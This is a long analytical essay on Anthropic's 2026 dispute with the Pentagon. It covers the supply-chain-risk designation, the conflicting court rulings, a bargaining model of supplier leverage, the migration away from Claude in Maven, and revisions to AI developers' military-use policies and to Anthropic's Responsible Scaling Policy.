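Much of the original case against Anthropic depended on the idea that it could interfere with a military system in use. Michael wrote of "backdoors" and said the company might disable its model during a battle. Anthropic produced evidence that it can neither use a backdoor nor disable a model, because it has no access to the model after delivery. To update a model, it must train a new one, which the Pentagon and the cloud provider test before anyone uses it. The government did not rebut this evidence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer noted that the government later dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter its government models after deployment.

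The refusals also look less serious in context. The CDC had been using Claude's ordinary commercial version, which declines some questions about dangerous diseases and similar subjects, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. The company responds to the fear of a veto by saying that it stated two limits openly and offered to help the Pentagon leave. Its lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the appeals court that a customer who does not trust a supplier can simply stop buying from it.

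These answers rule out a remote off switch, but Anthropic could still train a future Claude to refuse some requests, and testing might miss a refusal that appears only in rare circumstances. However, the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other black-box model. OpenAI, by its own account, runs classifiers on its classified service and can update them, which gives it more control over a working system than Anthropic has. If the power to alter a model made a supplier dangerous, OpenAI would be more dangerous than Anthropic. Yet the Pentagon trusts OpenAI more, and the most visible reason is that OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes".

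The government's claim of urgency is also hard to reconcile with its conduct. Swingle said the Pentagon chose the designation over a milder measure because it had to act quickly, but Hegseth ordered Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. Officials may have worried more about losing Claude suddenly than about continuing to use it. That would be a sensible reason for a phase-out, but it does not explain why they could not have given Anthropic a week to respond before designating it.

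Fifteen groups of outsiders filed briefs supporting Anthropic in the appeals court, and one filed a brief supporting the government. Anthropic's supporters include former service secretaries and retired senior officers, 149 former judges, technology trade associations, civil liberties organisations and Catholic theologians. The number of briefs is weak evidence about the legal merits, and the trade associations represent companies that have their own reasons to fear such designations. The former military leaders' support carries more weight because they might have been expected to sympathise with a commander who wants a dependable weapon. The 17 former security officials also warn that the ruling could deprive the government of useful models, and they cite the government's continued interest in Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking capabilities.

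### The California ruling

Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on March 26. She issued her final order on August 27 without a trial because the important facts were not in dispute. A company claiming retaliation under the First Amendment must show that its speech was a substantial reason for the government's action. The government can still win by showing that it would have done the same thing without that speech.

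Much of Anthropic's evidence came from Michael's memorandum. He wrote that the risk rose when the company "insisted on terms of service" that went beyond the law, and again when it began acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He was therefore treating press criticism as part of a security risk. Lin concluded from this passage and Hegseth's post about Anthropic's "arrogance" that the government wanted to make a public example of a critic. She also asked why officials who feared sabotage by Anthropic would keep negotiating with it. In April, while the designation was in force, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it.

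Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything else. She held that the company should have had a chance to respond before the government acted, that it does not meet § 3252's definition of a supply-chain risk, and that the Pentagon had given no adequate reasons. Anthropic lost on its argument that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers and on some claims against agencies that had done nothing or taken only interim steps. Lin also accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes. Thayer, who backed the government, agreed with her that national security "cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review", but he thought she gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces.

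Michael's "very close" email supports her conclusion less clearly than she suggests. As she says, it is a strange way to treat a supposed saboteur, which weakens the claim that officials feared sabotage. But it also helps the government on motive, because it is what one would expect if the real issue was the contract term and signing would have ended the dispute.

### The appeals ruling in Washington

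The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, was less sympathetic from the start. On April 8, three judges refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while they considered it. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in military purchasing during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reprints their order, which already described Anthropic's refusal as the "impetus" for the designation.

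The Pentagon then reconsidered the designation and reaffirmed it on June 3, according to *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026). Anthropic challenged that decision too, and the court combined the two cases. The court ruled for the government on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Rao joined it.

The outcome depended largely on the words "otherwise manipulate" in § 4713. Katsas read "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's account of Anthropic's petition (*Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). On that reading, a supplier can create the risk without any hostile purpose. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says Pentagon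 can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that it would train in more.

Katsas also argued that a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in the overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform. This is probably the weakest of his grounds, since Michael had called the use "clearly permitted" and Amodei had confirmed that Anthropic did not object. The Pentagon could have remained unsure after that assurance, but the government has produced little evidence that it did.

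On due process, the majority was satisfied that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and then let the company contest it. It treated the lack of an earlier hearing as harmless because a hearing would not have changed Hegseth's decision. That is very likely true, since he had announced the decision as final on social media. But the reasoning is uncomfortable because it requires less of officials who have firmly made up their minds before hearing from the other side.

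On free speech, Katsas held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a term it considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. The D.C. Circuit and Lin were partly addressing different questions. Lin had found retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism of how the Pentagon wanted to use AI. Officials could have been indifferent to the company's views on regulation and still have minded being embarrassed in the press, and Michael's memorandum suggests that they did mind. The majority was able to say it had "no quarrel" with the California ruling because the statutes differ and because Lin was also judging Trump's order and the secondary boycott.

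### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

At the May hearing, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the department" and noted that Congress wrote the statute to deal with hostile nations and other bad actors. In her dissent, she wrote that the statute does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk. *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, a Formosa Deportiva article that seems to reprint an ABC News report, quotes this part of the dissent. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary says she argued that Anthropic "did fall within" the definition, but that would mean she agreed with the majority, so the summary presumably omits a "not".

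A familiar rule of interpretation supports Henderson's reading. When a list of specific things ends in a general phrase, courts often limit the phrase to things of the same kind. The list in § 4713 covers sabotage, malicious functions and data extraction, then ends with "otherwise manipulate". Openly stating in a contract what a product may not do seems different in kind from those acts. The majority can reply that Congress presumably meant § 4713 to reach further than the older Pentagon statute, because it wrote "any person" in 2018 where the older statute says "an adversary". But that phrase concerns who can pose a risk and does not settle how bad the conduct has to be. Henderson has the stronger textual argument, though a court that usually defers to the military on security could reasonably find the question close.

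On October 13, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that presumptively covers every government contractor. That description favors Anthropic's side, since an agency head must still find that an exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure would be enough. But the court accepted those findings here on a thin record. The government told the court on November 18 that the case raises no legal question of broad significance, according to Foretek.

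On November 20, before the full court had decided whether to take the case, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it probably would, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Those cases show that the court is willing to reverse such rulings, but working out how often it does so would also require counting the petitions it turned down.

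### Refusing a term and criticising in public

The two rulings protect a company's speech much better than its bargaining position. Larch, the hypothetical developer described earlier, could face any of three situations.

In the first, Larch refuses an "any lawful use" clause and says nothing in public. Both courts would allow the Pentagon to buy from another company instead. Under the September ruling, the Pentagon could probably also bar other contractors from using Larch's model in Pentagon work if it can describe how Larch's control over the model creates a risk. Almost any developer that trains refusals into its models would fit that description. Larch keeps its civilian and commercial customers because § 4713 lets an agency protect only its own purchases, though the head of another agency could make the same finding.

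In the second, Larch signs the clause and then writes articles attacking the Pentagon's plans for autonomous weapons. If the government punished it for the articles, Lin's reasoning would apply directly, and the appeals court did not approve of punishing a critic in its ruling. Larch would still have to prove the motive. Trump and Hegseth announced theirs publicly, and Michael put his in a memorandum, but a more careful official would cite reliability without mentioning the press, or would quietly let the contract expire.

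Anthropic was in the third situation, refusing the term and explaining its refusal in public. In that situation, the result depends on which statute the government uses. Challenges under § 4713 go only to the D.C. Circuit, so if the Pentagon wanted to exclude another developer, it would have strong reason to use only that statute and not § 3252. Unless the full court intervenes, Lin's ruling would then do little for that developer beyond discouraging the broader penalties, such as the ban on unrelated business.

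This combination also matters most for public debate. A company that refuses a military term knows what the military asked for, while legislators and voters usually do not. The disagreement stays private unless the company speaks, but speaking gives the government a chance to argue later that the refusal alone caused whatever happened next. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer observed that the government "only had to win once" to put contractors that rely on Claude at risk. Any developer deciding how openly to refuse is in the same position.

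### Whether older quarrels caused the break

Anthropic had been on bad terms with parts of the administration well before 2026. In June 2025, Amodei publicly opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the administration's allies wanted, and that September the company endorsed a California bill on frontier AI safety. It also argued for tight limits on selling advanced chips to China while the administration was loosening them. In October 2025, David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, accused the company of stirring up fear to get rules that would burden smaller competitors, which he called regulatory capture. Officials also resented that the company had hired people from the Biden administration.

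Amodei thought politics had played a part. In a memo to employees on February 27, which later leaked, he wrote that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic because it did not support Trump and did support regulation, as well as because it held to its limits. Trump's post that day called the company "radical left" and "woke". Hegseth's post mocked its links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has long funded work on AI risk. These political insults suggest that the two men were not concerned only with a contract term.

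However, neither post mentions state laws, chip exports or regulation, and the timing does not fit a purely political explanation. The Pentagon gave Anthropic its $200 million agreement in July 2025, a month after Amodei had opposed the ban on state laws. Anthropic says the demand for "all lawful uses" came in September, before Sacks made his accusation. Hegseth's January strategy applied that demand to every supplier. Michael was still trying to reach a deal after the designation. If Anthropic had signed by 5 p.m. on February 27, it would probably have remained a Pentagon supplier even though Sacks disliked it.

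Politics explains the punishment of Anthropic better than it explains the company's break with the Pentagon. A customer that cannot agree on terms with a supplier normally lets the contract lapse, and Amodei had offered to help with that. Ordering the housing finance regulator to stop using Claude does not help a commander in the field, nor does forbidding a defense contractor to use it for unrelated work. Those measures appear to reflect anger, some of which came from the older quarrels and the weeks of hostile press coverage.

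There is no good comparison to test this against. The best one would be a developer that was friendly with the White House and flatly refused the same term. OpenAI comes closest, but it accepted "all lawful purposes" before negotiating limits of its own. Messages between the White House and the Pentagon from the days before February 24 would help more, particularly if they show who proposed extending the ban beyond the Pentagon and whether anyone suggested doing the same to other companies that might refuse.

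## Dependence, replacement and bargaining power

A customer can evidently depend on a supplier and still get its way on terms. When Hegseth announced the designation on February 27, 2026, a day before the war with Iran began, the Pentagon had almost no other model for classified work. Its contract brought in, at most, a tiny share of Anthropic's revenue. Those facts seemed to favor Anthropic, but the Pentagon kept its "any lawful use" rule and spent the next seven months removing Claude.

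### A bargaining condition

What follows is a simplified illustration, and nobody in the dispute used it. A developer wants to keep a term in its contract, such as a ban on one kind of use. Four quantities matter, each added up over the years that the side in question is planning for:

- **T** is what the term costs the state: missions it cannot carry out with this model, plus the trouble if other suppliers ask for the same term.
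- **R** is what it costs the state to replace the developer: new software, security approvals, retraining, and worse work in the meantime.
- **V** is what the term is worth to the developer, including its principles, its reputation and any staff who would leave without it.
- **P** is what refusing costs the developer: the lost contract plus any further punishment.

The developer can count on keeping the term only if R > T and V > P, because the state would rather switch suppliers if R < T, and the developer would rather give in if V < P.

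Suppose Larch, a hypothetical developer, forbids a defense agency to use its model to choose targets. The ban costs the agency $200 million, but replacing Larch would cost $300 million. Larch values the ban at $150 million, more than the $100 million contract it could lose by insisting on it. Larch therefore insists, and the agency reluctantly signs. Then a rival's model is approved for the same network, and the cost of replacing Larch falls to $80 million. The agency now switches because replacing Larch costs less than accepting the ban, even though Larch and its ban have not changed.

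Or suppose no rival appears, but the agency threatens to bar its other contractors from using Larch, which would cost the company $1 billion. Larch has good reason to give in, even though the agency would be spending $300 million to avoid a $200 million problem. Larch could refuse and bet that the agency won't follow through, but it would have to be fairly sure that the agency counts costs the same way, and an agency that wants to frighten other suppliers might not.

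Time also matters, because replacement is mostly a one-off cost while a restriction lasts as long as the contract. If a term costs $50 million a year, accepting it is cheaper than a $300 million replacement for the first six years and more expensive after that. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, seems to have been thinking about the longer term. WTOP News' *Pentagon's chief tech officer says he clashed with AI company Anthropic* (2026) describes a podcast in which he said the debate was partly about Golden Dome, a planned missile defense program that would put US weapons in space. In his example, the United States has 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, and a human operator may be unable to tell what to shoot at. He wanted a partner for autonomous systems because "someday it'll be real". The limit on autonomous weapons may therefore have had little effect on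 the Pentagon in 2026, when Amodei was saying that Claude could not do such work reliably, but a large effect on the plans of officials who expected a later model to manage it.

### The contract's money and the threat of exclusion

The July 2025 agreement had a ceiling of $200 million over two years, or about $100 million a year. That is about 0.7% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in February 2026, which was about $14 billion. Sales through Palantir and Amazon would add something, but there is no public figure for them.

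The government's leverage came from its power to keep other customers away. Anthropic told the appeals court that the designation could cost it hundreds of millions or billions of dollars in business. A loss of $500 million would be five times the contract's yearly maximum. A loss of $3 billion would be thirty times that maximum and about 21% of the company's annualized revenue. Both amounts are examples from the range Anthropic claimed, which is unverified.

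Hegseth's first wording, a ban on "any commercial activity", would also have covered suppliers' sales to Anthropic. Nvidia, which does business with the military, sells Anthropic the chips it needs to survive, according to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026). The danger shrank within a week. After the Pentagon sent its formal notice, Microsoft's lawyers concluded that Microsoft could keep offering Claude to every customer except the Pentagon, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon informed Anthropic it is a supply chain risk, official says*.

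In February, a senior Pentagon official said that replacing Claude would be "an enormous pain in the ass" and that the department would make sure Anthropic would "pay a price for forcing our hand" (Fortune, 2026). In the terms of the illustration, the official thought R was high and meant to raise P.

Anthropic refused anyway. *Trump directs US government agencies to stop using Anthropic products* (Judson, Wingrove and Eastland) quotes the company as saying that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position. Any negotiator would say that, so the refusal itself is better evidence of the company's resolve. Anthropic may have valued its limits above any likely loss, or it may have expected the courts to undo most of the penalty. Its offer to help the Pentagon move to another provider was responsible, especially with a war about to begin, but it weakened the company's bargaining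 power by making Claude easier to replace.

### Claude's place in Maven

The military relied on Claude most visibly in Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence and helps analysts find points of interest and possible targets. Palantir negotiated a deal to use Anthropic's tools in the second half of 2024, according to Judson and colleagues. According to the BBC's account in MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, data from Maven went to Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying potential targets, and officials often used the technology to prepare one-page briefs for their superiors.

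Claude had no direct control over weapons. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that Claude sat "on top" of existing software and worked more like a chatbot than an agent acting on its own. It was still part of the attack on Iran. Startmag's *The Pentagon drops Anthropic and puts Palantir in difficulty* relays a Washington Post report that the military used Maven in striking as many as 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

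For a while, Anthropic had bargaining power because it was hard to replace. In September 2025, two senior officials complained that the company would not let contractors use Claude for some law enforcement work, including surveillance of US citizens. Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use*, reported that in some cases Claude was the only top-tier model cleared for top secret work. Contractors in those cases had no equally good alternative. Despite the complaints, Anthropic did not make an exception.

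Palantir's position was stronger than Anthropic's. Its Maven-related contracts with the Pentagon and other security agencies are potentially worth more than $1 billion, according to a Reuters report in The Star's *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Anthropic's Claude* (2026). That is at least five times the ceiling of Anthropic's agreement. The Pentagon was committing itself to Maven while removing the platform's best-known model. Within a month of the break, it had reportedly decided to make Maven a "program of record", a status that makes it easier to adopt across the military (Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026)).

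### How long the removal took

Hegseth's six-month period would have ended on August 27. Breaking Defense compared internal memos and found that the deadline then moved twice (*Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1*, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Step | Deadline or status |
|---|---|---|
| February 27 | Hegseth announces a six-month phase-out | August 27 |
| March 6 | The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, allows 180 days | September 2 |
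| April 2 | Davies issues a second memo with a new 180 days | September 29 |
| July 9 | The Air Force Research Laboratory writes to its contractors | September 1, for those contractors |
| September 10 | Michael describes progress to reporters | About 90% moved |
| October 5 | The Pentagon answers a BBC question | Use "has ceased" |

The March memo covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defense and cyber warfare, according to CBS News. Only Davies could grant exemptions, and only for mission-critical work. The April memo was almost identical, but it no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk". Judge Lin had blocked the government's measures a week earlier, which probably explains the change.

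Some of the delay had little to do with technology. The Air Force did not issue its own order, which was less than a page long, until May 21, seven weeks after the April memo. The period from February 27 to October 5 was 220 days, compared with the 181 that Hegseth had allowed. It includes weeks when offices were waiting for instructions, so it overstates how hard it was to replace Claude.

Accounts of the last month conflict. According to Vincent, Michael said on September 10 that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". The BBC's sources said that in the week before the October statement, the department was still using Claude for analysis, intelligence gathering and operations against Iran. Both accounts could be right if the remaining 10% included heavily used systems. Michael did not specify whether his 90% referred to systems, users or amount of work.

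The October statement may also have been too broad. On November 20, a CNBC interviewer asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude. He answered, "Not for sort of war activities", then added supply-chain work and the things that Anthropic refuses to do (Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). His answer leaves room for other uses. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Claude Mythos in June, and Trump's June memorandum on AI in national security allowed for a waiver, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (2026). Michael had told CNBC in May that the government was handling Mythos separately because it can find and patch security flaws. If the agency still uses Mythos, the Pentagon has kept the one Anthropic model it could not replace while removing the others.

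### What the migration required

Replacing Claude was difficult because of what people had built around it. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models", but Maven contained prompts and workflows that developers had made with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One of Reuters' sources said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. Elsewhere in the Pentagon, staff stood to lose agents they had made to search large amounts of data.

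A workflow might use Claude to read 200 drone reports each morning and list the vehicles seen near a bridge, with a time and a confidence level for each. A second program would then put the vehicles on a map. If a replacement model wrote the times in a different format, the map would come up blank, and an engineer could fix the problem in an afternoon. But if the new model also left out the doubtful sightings that Claude listed as "low confidence", nobody would notice until someone ran both models on the same old reports. The engineer would then have to rewrite the prompt, security staff would have to review the changed system, and the analysts would have to learn which mistakes to look for.

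Kahn was worried about that last step because people tend to trust automated systems too much. She expected this risk to rise slightly during the change, since users would keep checking for Claude's typical errors while the new model made different ones. The Pentagon took on this added safety risk during a war.

Joe Saunders, head of the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters in March that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. The Pentagon says the whole move took a little over seven. His estimate may have been too high for this case, or officials may have shortened the reviews. Some approvals may also have been under way already, since OpenAI and xAI had signed agreements for classified work in February. The Pentagon accepted the burden of replacing a leading model even in wartime, and officials will know this the next time a developer insists on a term.

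Much of the disruption fell on people who had no say in the ban. One contractor told Reuters that career IT staff "hate this move" because they had finally got military users comfortable with AI. In some offices, staff went back to searching data by hand in Excel. Some users delayed the switch because they were still building workflows with Claude, and the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay in the hope of a settlement. An official said others complied because nobody wanted to "end their career over this". Dependence helps a supplier only if the disruption matters to the person who decides. Hegseth had publicly committed himself to the ban, and he had less reason to care about losing a workflow than the analysts who built it.

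### Rivals, joint refusal and common terms

How hard it is to replace one developer depends on what its rivals will accept. Each new supplier that accepted the Pentagon's standard, beginning with xAI and OpenAI in February, made the next refusal easier to ignore.

A joint refusal would change this. In Larch's case, the arrival of a rival cut the cost of replacement to $80 million. If every rival insisted on the same ban, the agency would gain nothing by switching and would have to accept the ban or do without a leading model. If doing without one cost $600 million, the agency would probably accept a ban that cost $200 million.

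Developers seem unlikely to manage a joint refusal to supply the government. Each could win the business by agreeing to supply it, and none could be sure that the others would keep refusing. An explicit agreement between competitors to refuse a customer could also break antitrust law. The government would still have downloadable models such as Llama, and it might invoke the Defense Production Act.

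Even so, Axios reported that some on the government's side feared Amodei's public stand would appeal to engineers at rival companies and spoil later dealings with those companies. The fear had some basis, as the D.C. Circuit's docket lists a brief supporting Anthropic that employees of OpenAI and Google filed in their personal capacities, though both companies kept selling to the Pentagon.

OpenAI had tried a different solution by asking the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to every AI company. Common terms would have achieved part of what a joint refusal could, without competitors having to coordinate, because no developer could have won a contract by dropping a limit that every contract contained. But the limits would have been the ones OpenAI accepted, with their hedged wording on weapons and surveillance, and a developer that wanted stricter limits would still have had to negotiate for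 them alone.

The Pentagon has not announced any such offer. Trump could have set common terms for every national security agency in his June memorandum. He did not do so, or even require other agencies to adopt the Pentagon's "all lawful uses" standard, according to The Star's *Trump signs AI memo addressing issues in Anthropic-Pentagon feud* (2026).

The Pentagon went to the trouble of replacing Anthropic over two limits, then within days accepted weaker versions of both from OpenAI. The differences in wording may have justified the switch, but officials probably also cared about the example Anthropic would set for other suppliers if its refusal succeeded.

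### Making every model replaceable

The government's answer is to avoid depending on any one developer. In the June memorandum, the White House blamed previous administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". Palantir brought Claude into Maven under Biden, but the Pentagon was still relying on Claude for nearly all its classified AI work more than a year after Trump returned to office.

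The academics Wei and Shu make the fullest case for this approach in their paper on military AI. They call their goal "decision sovereignty", meaning that the state keeps control over how it makes decisions with AI, including which model handles a task, when a version changes, what the system refuses to do and who approves the result. They also describe a supplier's "withdrawal leverage". Once an institution has built its work around one model, the possibility of losing access affects its bargaining with the supplier, even if the supplier means no harm.

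Their design puts state-owned software between the model and the people who act on its output. The software converts every model's answers into a common format, chooses which model to use, applies the state's own restrictions, and records the prompts and versions. It sends difficult cases to a person and has a fallback for when a model is unavailable. Their proposed test for buyers is whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification.

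In the drone example, a common format would have kept the map from going blank. The doubtful sightings would still have disappeared, because a format doesn't affect which sightings a model reports. The agency would also have to keep several models approved and tested at all times, and pay for that even in years when no developer left. Wei and Shu offer no experiment or cost estimate, and they keep the workings of their own system secret, so their paper states the goal clearly but gives little evidence that a military could reach it cheaply.

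The design also includes a limit that may resemble Anthropic's own. Wei and Shu say that a model's output must never directly trigger the use of force, and that an authorised person must approve any such action. Taken literally, this would rule out the automatic missile defense that Michael described. But the state would control this rule and could remove it without asking a supplier.

For developers, replaceability means R stays low. A safety term would then survive only if it burdened the government very little, if officials came to agree with it, or if every supplier insisted on it. But the government still needs suppliers. In his 2023 study, Bowne asked how the Pentagon could attract AI firms, since commercial industry pays for most AI development and does so mainly for civilian uses. A reputation for punishing suppliers could eventually drive some away, though that had not visibly happened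 by May, when eight companies signed.

Even if the Pentagon replaces a model, it still depends on the integrators that supply the systems around it. The Defense Intelligence Agency says it built its MARS system mostly from off-the-shelf commercial software, with a modular design open to different products. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Palantir has been fighting the agency over MARS and claims the agency is spending heavily to build a system from scratch, with unreliable results. A senior national security official told Axios that there might be "swift action" to give any company a fair chance to compete. Palantir could therefore appeal to open competition to win a place for its own platform. Maven would probably be much harder for the Pentagon to replace than Claude was.

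## Changes in developers' policies and public positions

Palantir's Maven software grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used Google's AI to analyse drone footage. In April 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a petition asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the partnership, and dozens resigned the next month, according to Kelleher's *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Google confirmed that it would not renew the contract and published a set of AI principles days later, CBS News reported in *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*.

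In those principles, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". It said it would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. Pichai did not explain how anyone would enforce the promise. A defense contract had led Google to make its policy stricter because its own staff objected to the work, but most later changes to developers' policies loosened the rules.

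### Revisions since 2024

The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) quotes OpenAI's old ban, and NDTV quoted Meta's. The other sources are the companies' own publications: Google's *Responsible AI*, and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026), and post first offering Claude to intelligence agencies.

| Date | Developer | Old wording | New wording | Distance from a defense deal | Source |
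|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 10, 2024 | OpenAI | No "weapons development" or "military and warfare" | No use to "harm yourself or others", for example to "develop or use weapons" | Work with a Pentagon research agency already under way; Anduril deal 11 months later | The Intercept |
| June 2024 | Anthropic | One policy for "anyone who uses Anthropic's products and services" | Selected agencies may do "legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis" | Same announcement; Palantir deal more than four months later | Anthropic |
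| Nov 2024 | Meta | No use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications" or espionage | The same ban, with an exception for US agencies and their contractors | Same announcement | NDTV |
| Feb 4, 2025 | Google | No weapons made to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people" | Case-by-case review of "whether the benefits substantially outweigh potential risks" | $200 million agreement 160 days later | Google |
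| Mar 16, 2026 | Anthropic | Limits that stay in force for agencies: weapons, censorship, disinformation, malicious cyber operations | The same list plus "domestic surveillance" | 12 days after the formal notices designating the company a supply-chain risk | Anthropic |

A developer might loosen a rule because an existing customer demands it, because it hopes to win a new customer, or because its rivals and the political mood are pushing every company to do the same. The timing of the change helps distinguish these explanations but is rarely conclusive.

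OpenAI comes closest to having changed a rule for an existing customer. Its spokesperson first described the new policy as a rewrite for clarity and mentioned national security only in a later email to The Intercept. OpenAI was "already working with DARPA", the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software, according to a statement in Army Technology. The company said it was unclear whether the old ban on "military" uses allowed this work.

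That explains why OpenAI wanted some change, but not why it removed the whole category, since an exception for defensive cybersecurity would have covered the DARPA work. The broader deletion also let OpenAI compete for a "lucrative market", as Palazzolo wrote that month in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You*. For example, OpenAI's tools could now help analysts interpret data. OpenAI partnered with Anduril on drone defenses before the end of the year. The old ban would have prohibited that partnership, which fits awkwardly even with the new rule against developing weapons.

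Heidy Khlaaf, then at the security firm Trail of Bits, told The Intercept that OpenAI's new policy emphasized "flexibility and compliance with the law", whereas the old one had clearly forbidden military work. This was two years before Hegseth made lawfulness the Pentagon's only test. But the old ban may have had little effect. OpenAI had earlier declined to say whether it would enforce the ban, and US military personnel already appeared to be using custom ChatGPT bots for paperwork.

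Anthropic changed its rule in order to sell to governments, and more or less acknowledged this. It announced that Claude was available on a marketplace for intelligence agencies, and in the same post described adapting its service agreements to governments' "unique needs, missions, and legal authorities." The exception was much narrower than OpenAI's deletion. It allowed uses such as exposing covert influence campaigns and warning of possible military activity, but kept the ban on designing or using weapons.

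Anthropic also lists what it considers before granting an exception, including the agency's willingness "to engage in ongoing dialogue with Anthropic". An agency that talks to the company may therefore get more freedom in using Claude. This is an unusually direct attempt to use a sale to gain access to government, though an agency could meet with the company and still ignore its advice.

Meta's policy had forbidden military uses of Llama, but the company made an exception for the US government and its contractors. Money is a weak explanation for the exception, because Llama is free to download. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Clegg (2024) argued that American open models should become the world's standard before Chinese ones did. He named Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril among Meta's partners but did not mention the policy, which the decision appeared to violate according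 to *Meta now allows military agencies to access its AI software* (Assaad, 2024). Clegg also put the responsibility for ethical use on the countries that deploy AI. Meta now left the US government and its contractors to judge which military uses were acceptable.

Politics is a more plausible cause in Google's case. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) pointed out that the company dropped its pledge 15 days after President Trump's inauguration, which Pichai attended. Google cited a "global competition taking place for AI leadership" and said democracies should lead in AI. But the company had been moving back towards the Pentagon for years. A letter from Senator Markey's office about the dropped pledge cites a Wired article on that return from 2021, when Biden was president.

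In its 2018 principles, Google already told staff to weigh benefits against risks. In 2025 it kept a similar test but removed the list of things it would refuse to build. *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), by the privacy group EPIC, links the change to the promise Google made after the Maven protest. The old list would not have prevented Google from selling logistics software to the Pentagon, but it would have made the warfighting applications in the July 2025 agreement much harder to defend to employees, who could have quoted the list.

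Four developers loosened their rules within 13 months. The hope of winning government business, together with similar moves by rivals, fits the dates better than the influence of the Trump administration, which cannot explain the three changes made before Trump returned to office. There is also no known case in which the Pentagon signed a contract and then made the developer rewrite its public policy. If this explanation is right, a developer can lose some independence just by preparing to compete for a contract.

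Anthropic's 2026 revision is the only one in the table that adds a limit, though the limit may not be new. The page is dated March 16, but that does not establish when Anthropic added "domestic surveillance". Both lists give examples of restrictions that continue to apply, so Anthropic may have always prohibited domestic surveillance and begun to mention it only when surveillance became controversial.

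Anthropic's public page on exceptions for government customers is a poor basis for judging the company's independence, because it omits most of what Anthropic conceded to the Pentagon. The page says the ban on designing or using weapons still applies to these customers, but in its talks with the Pentagon Anthropic had already given up all but two of its restrictions. The exceptions also cover only models at the second of Anthropic's safety levels, although the company had moved some models to the stricter third level in May 2025.

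### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

On February 24, 2026, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum, Anthropic published a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* said that together the two events "arguably paint a chilling picture". A CNN report carried by KRDO cites a source who said the policy change had nothing to do with the Pentagon talks. The source is anonymous and may well work for Anthropic, so the denial is weak evidence by itself, and the changes to the policy are a better guide to whether the talks influenced it.

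Under earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the required safeguards depended on a model's capabilities. If a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to put specified safeguards in place, and pause development and deployment if it could not. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the new version drops the pause. It also turns some of the most demanding future measures, such as security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model, into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic will adopt these if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. It kept its existing safeguards and promised regular risk reports and a published list of safety goals.

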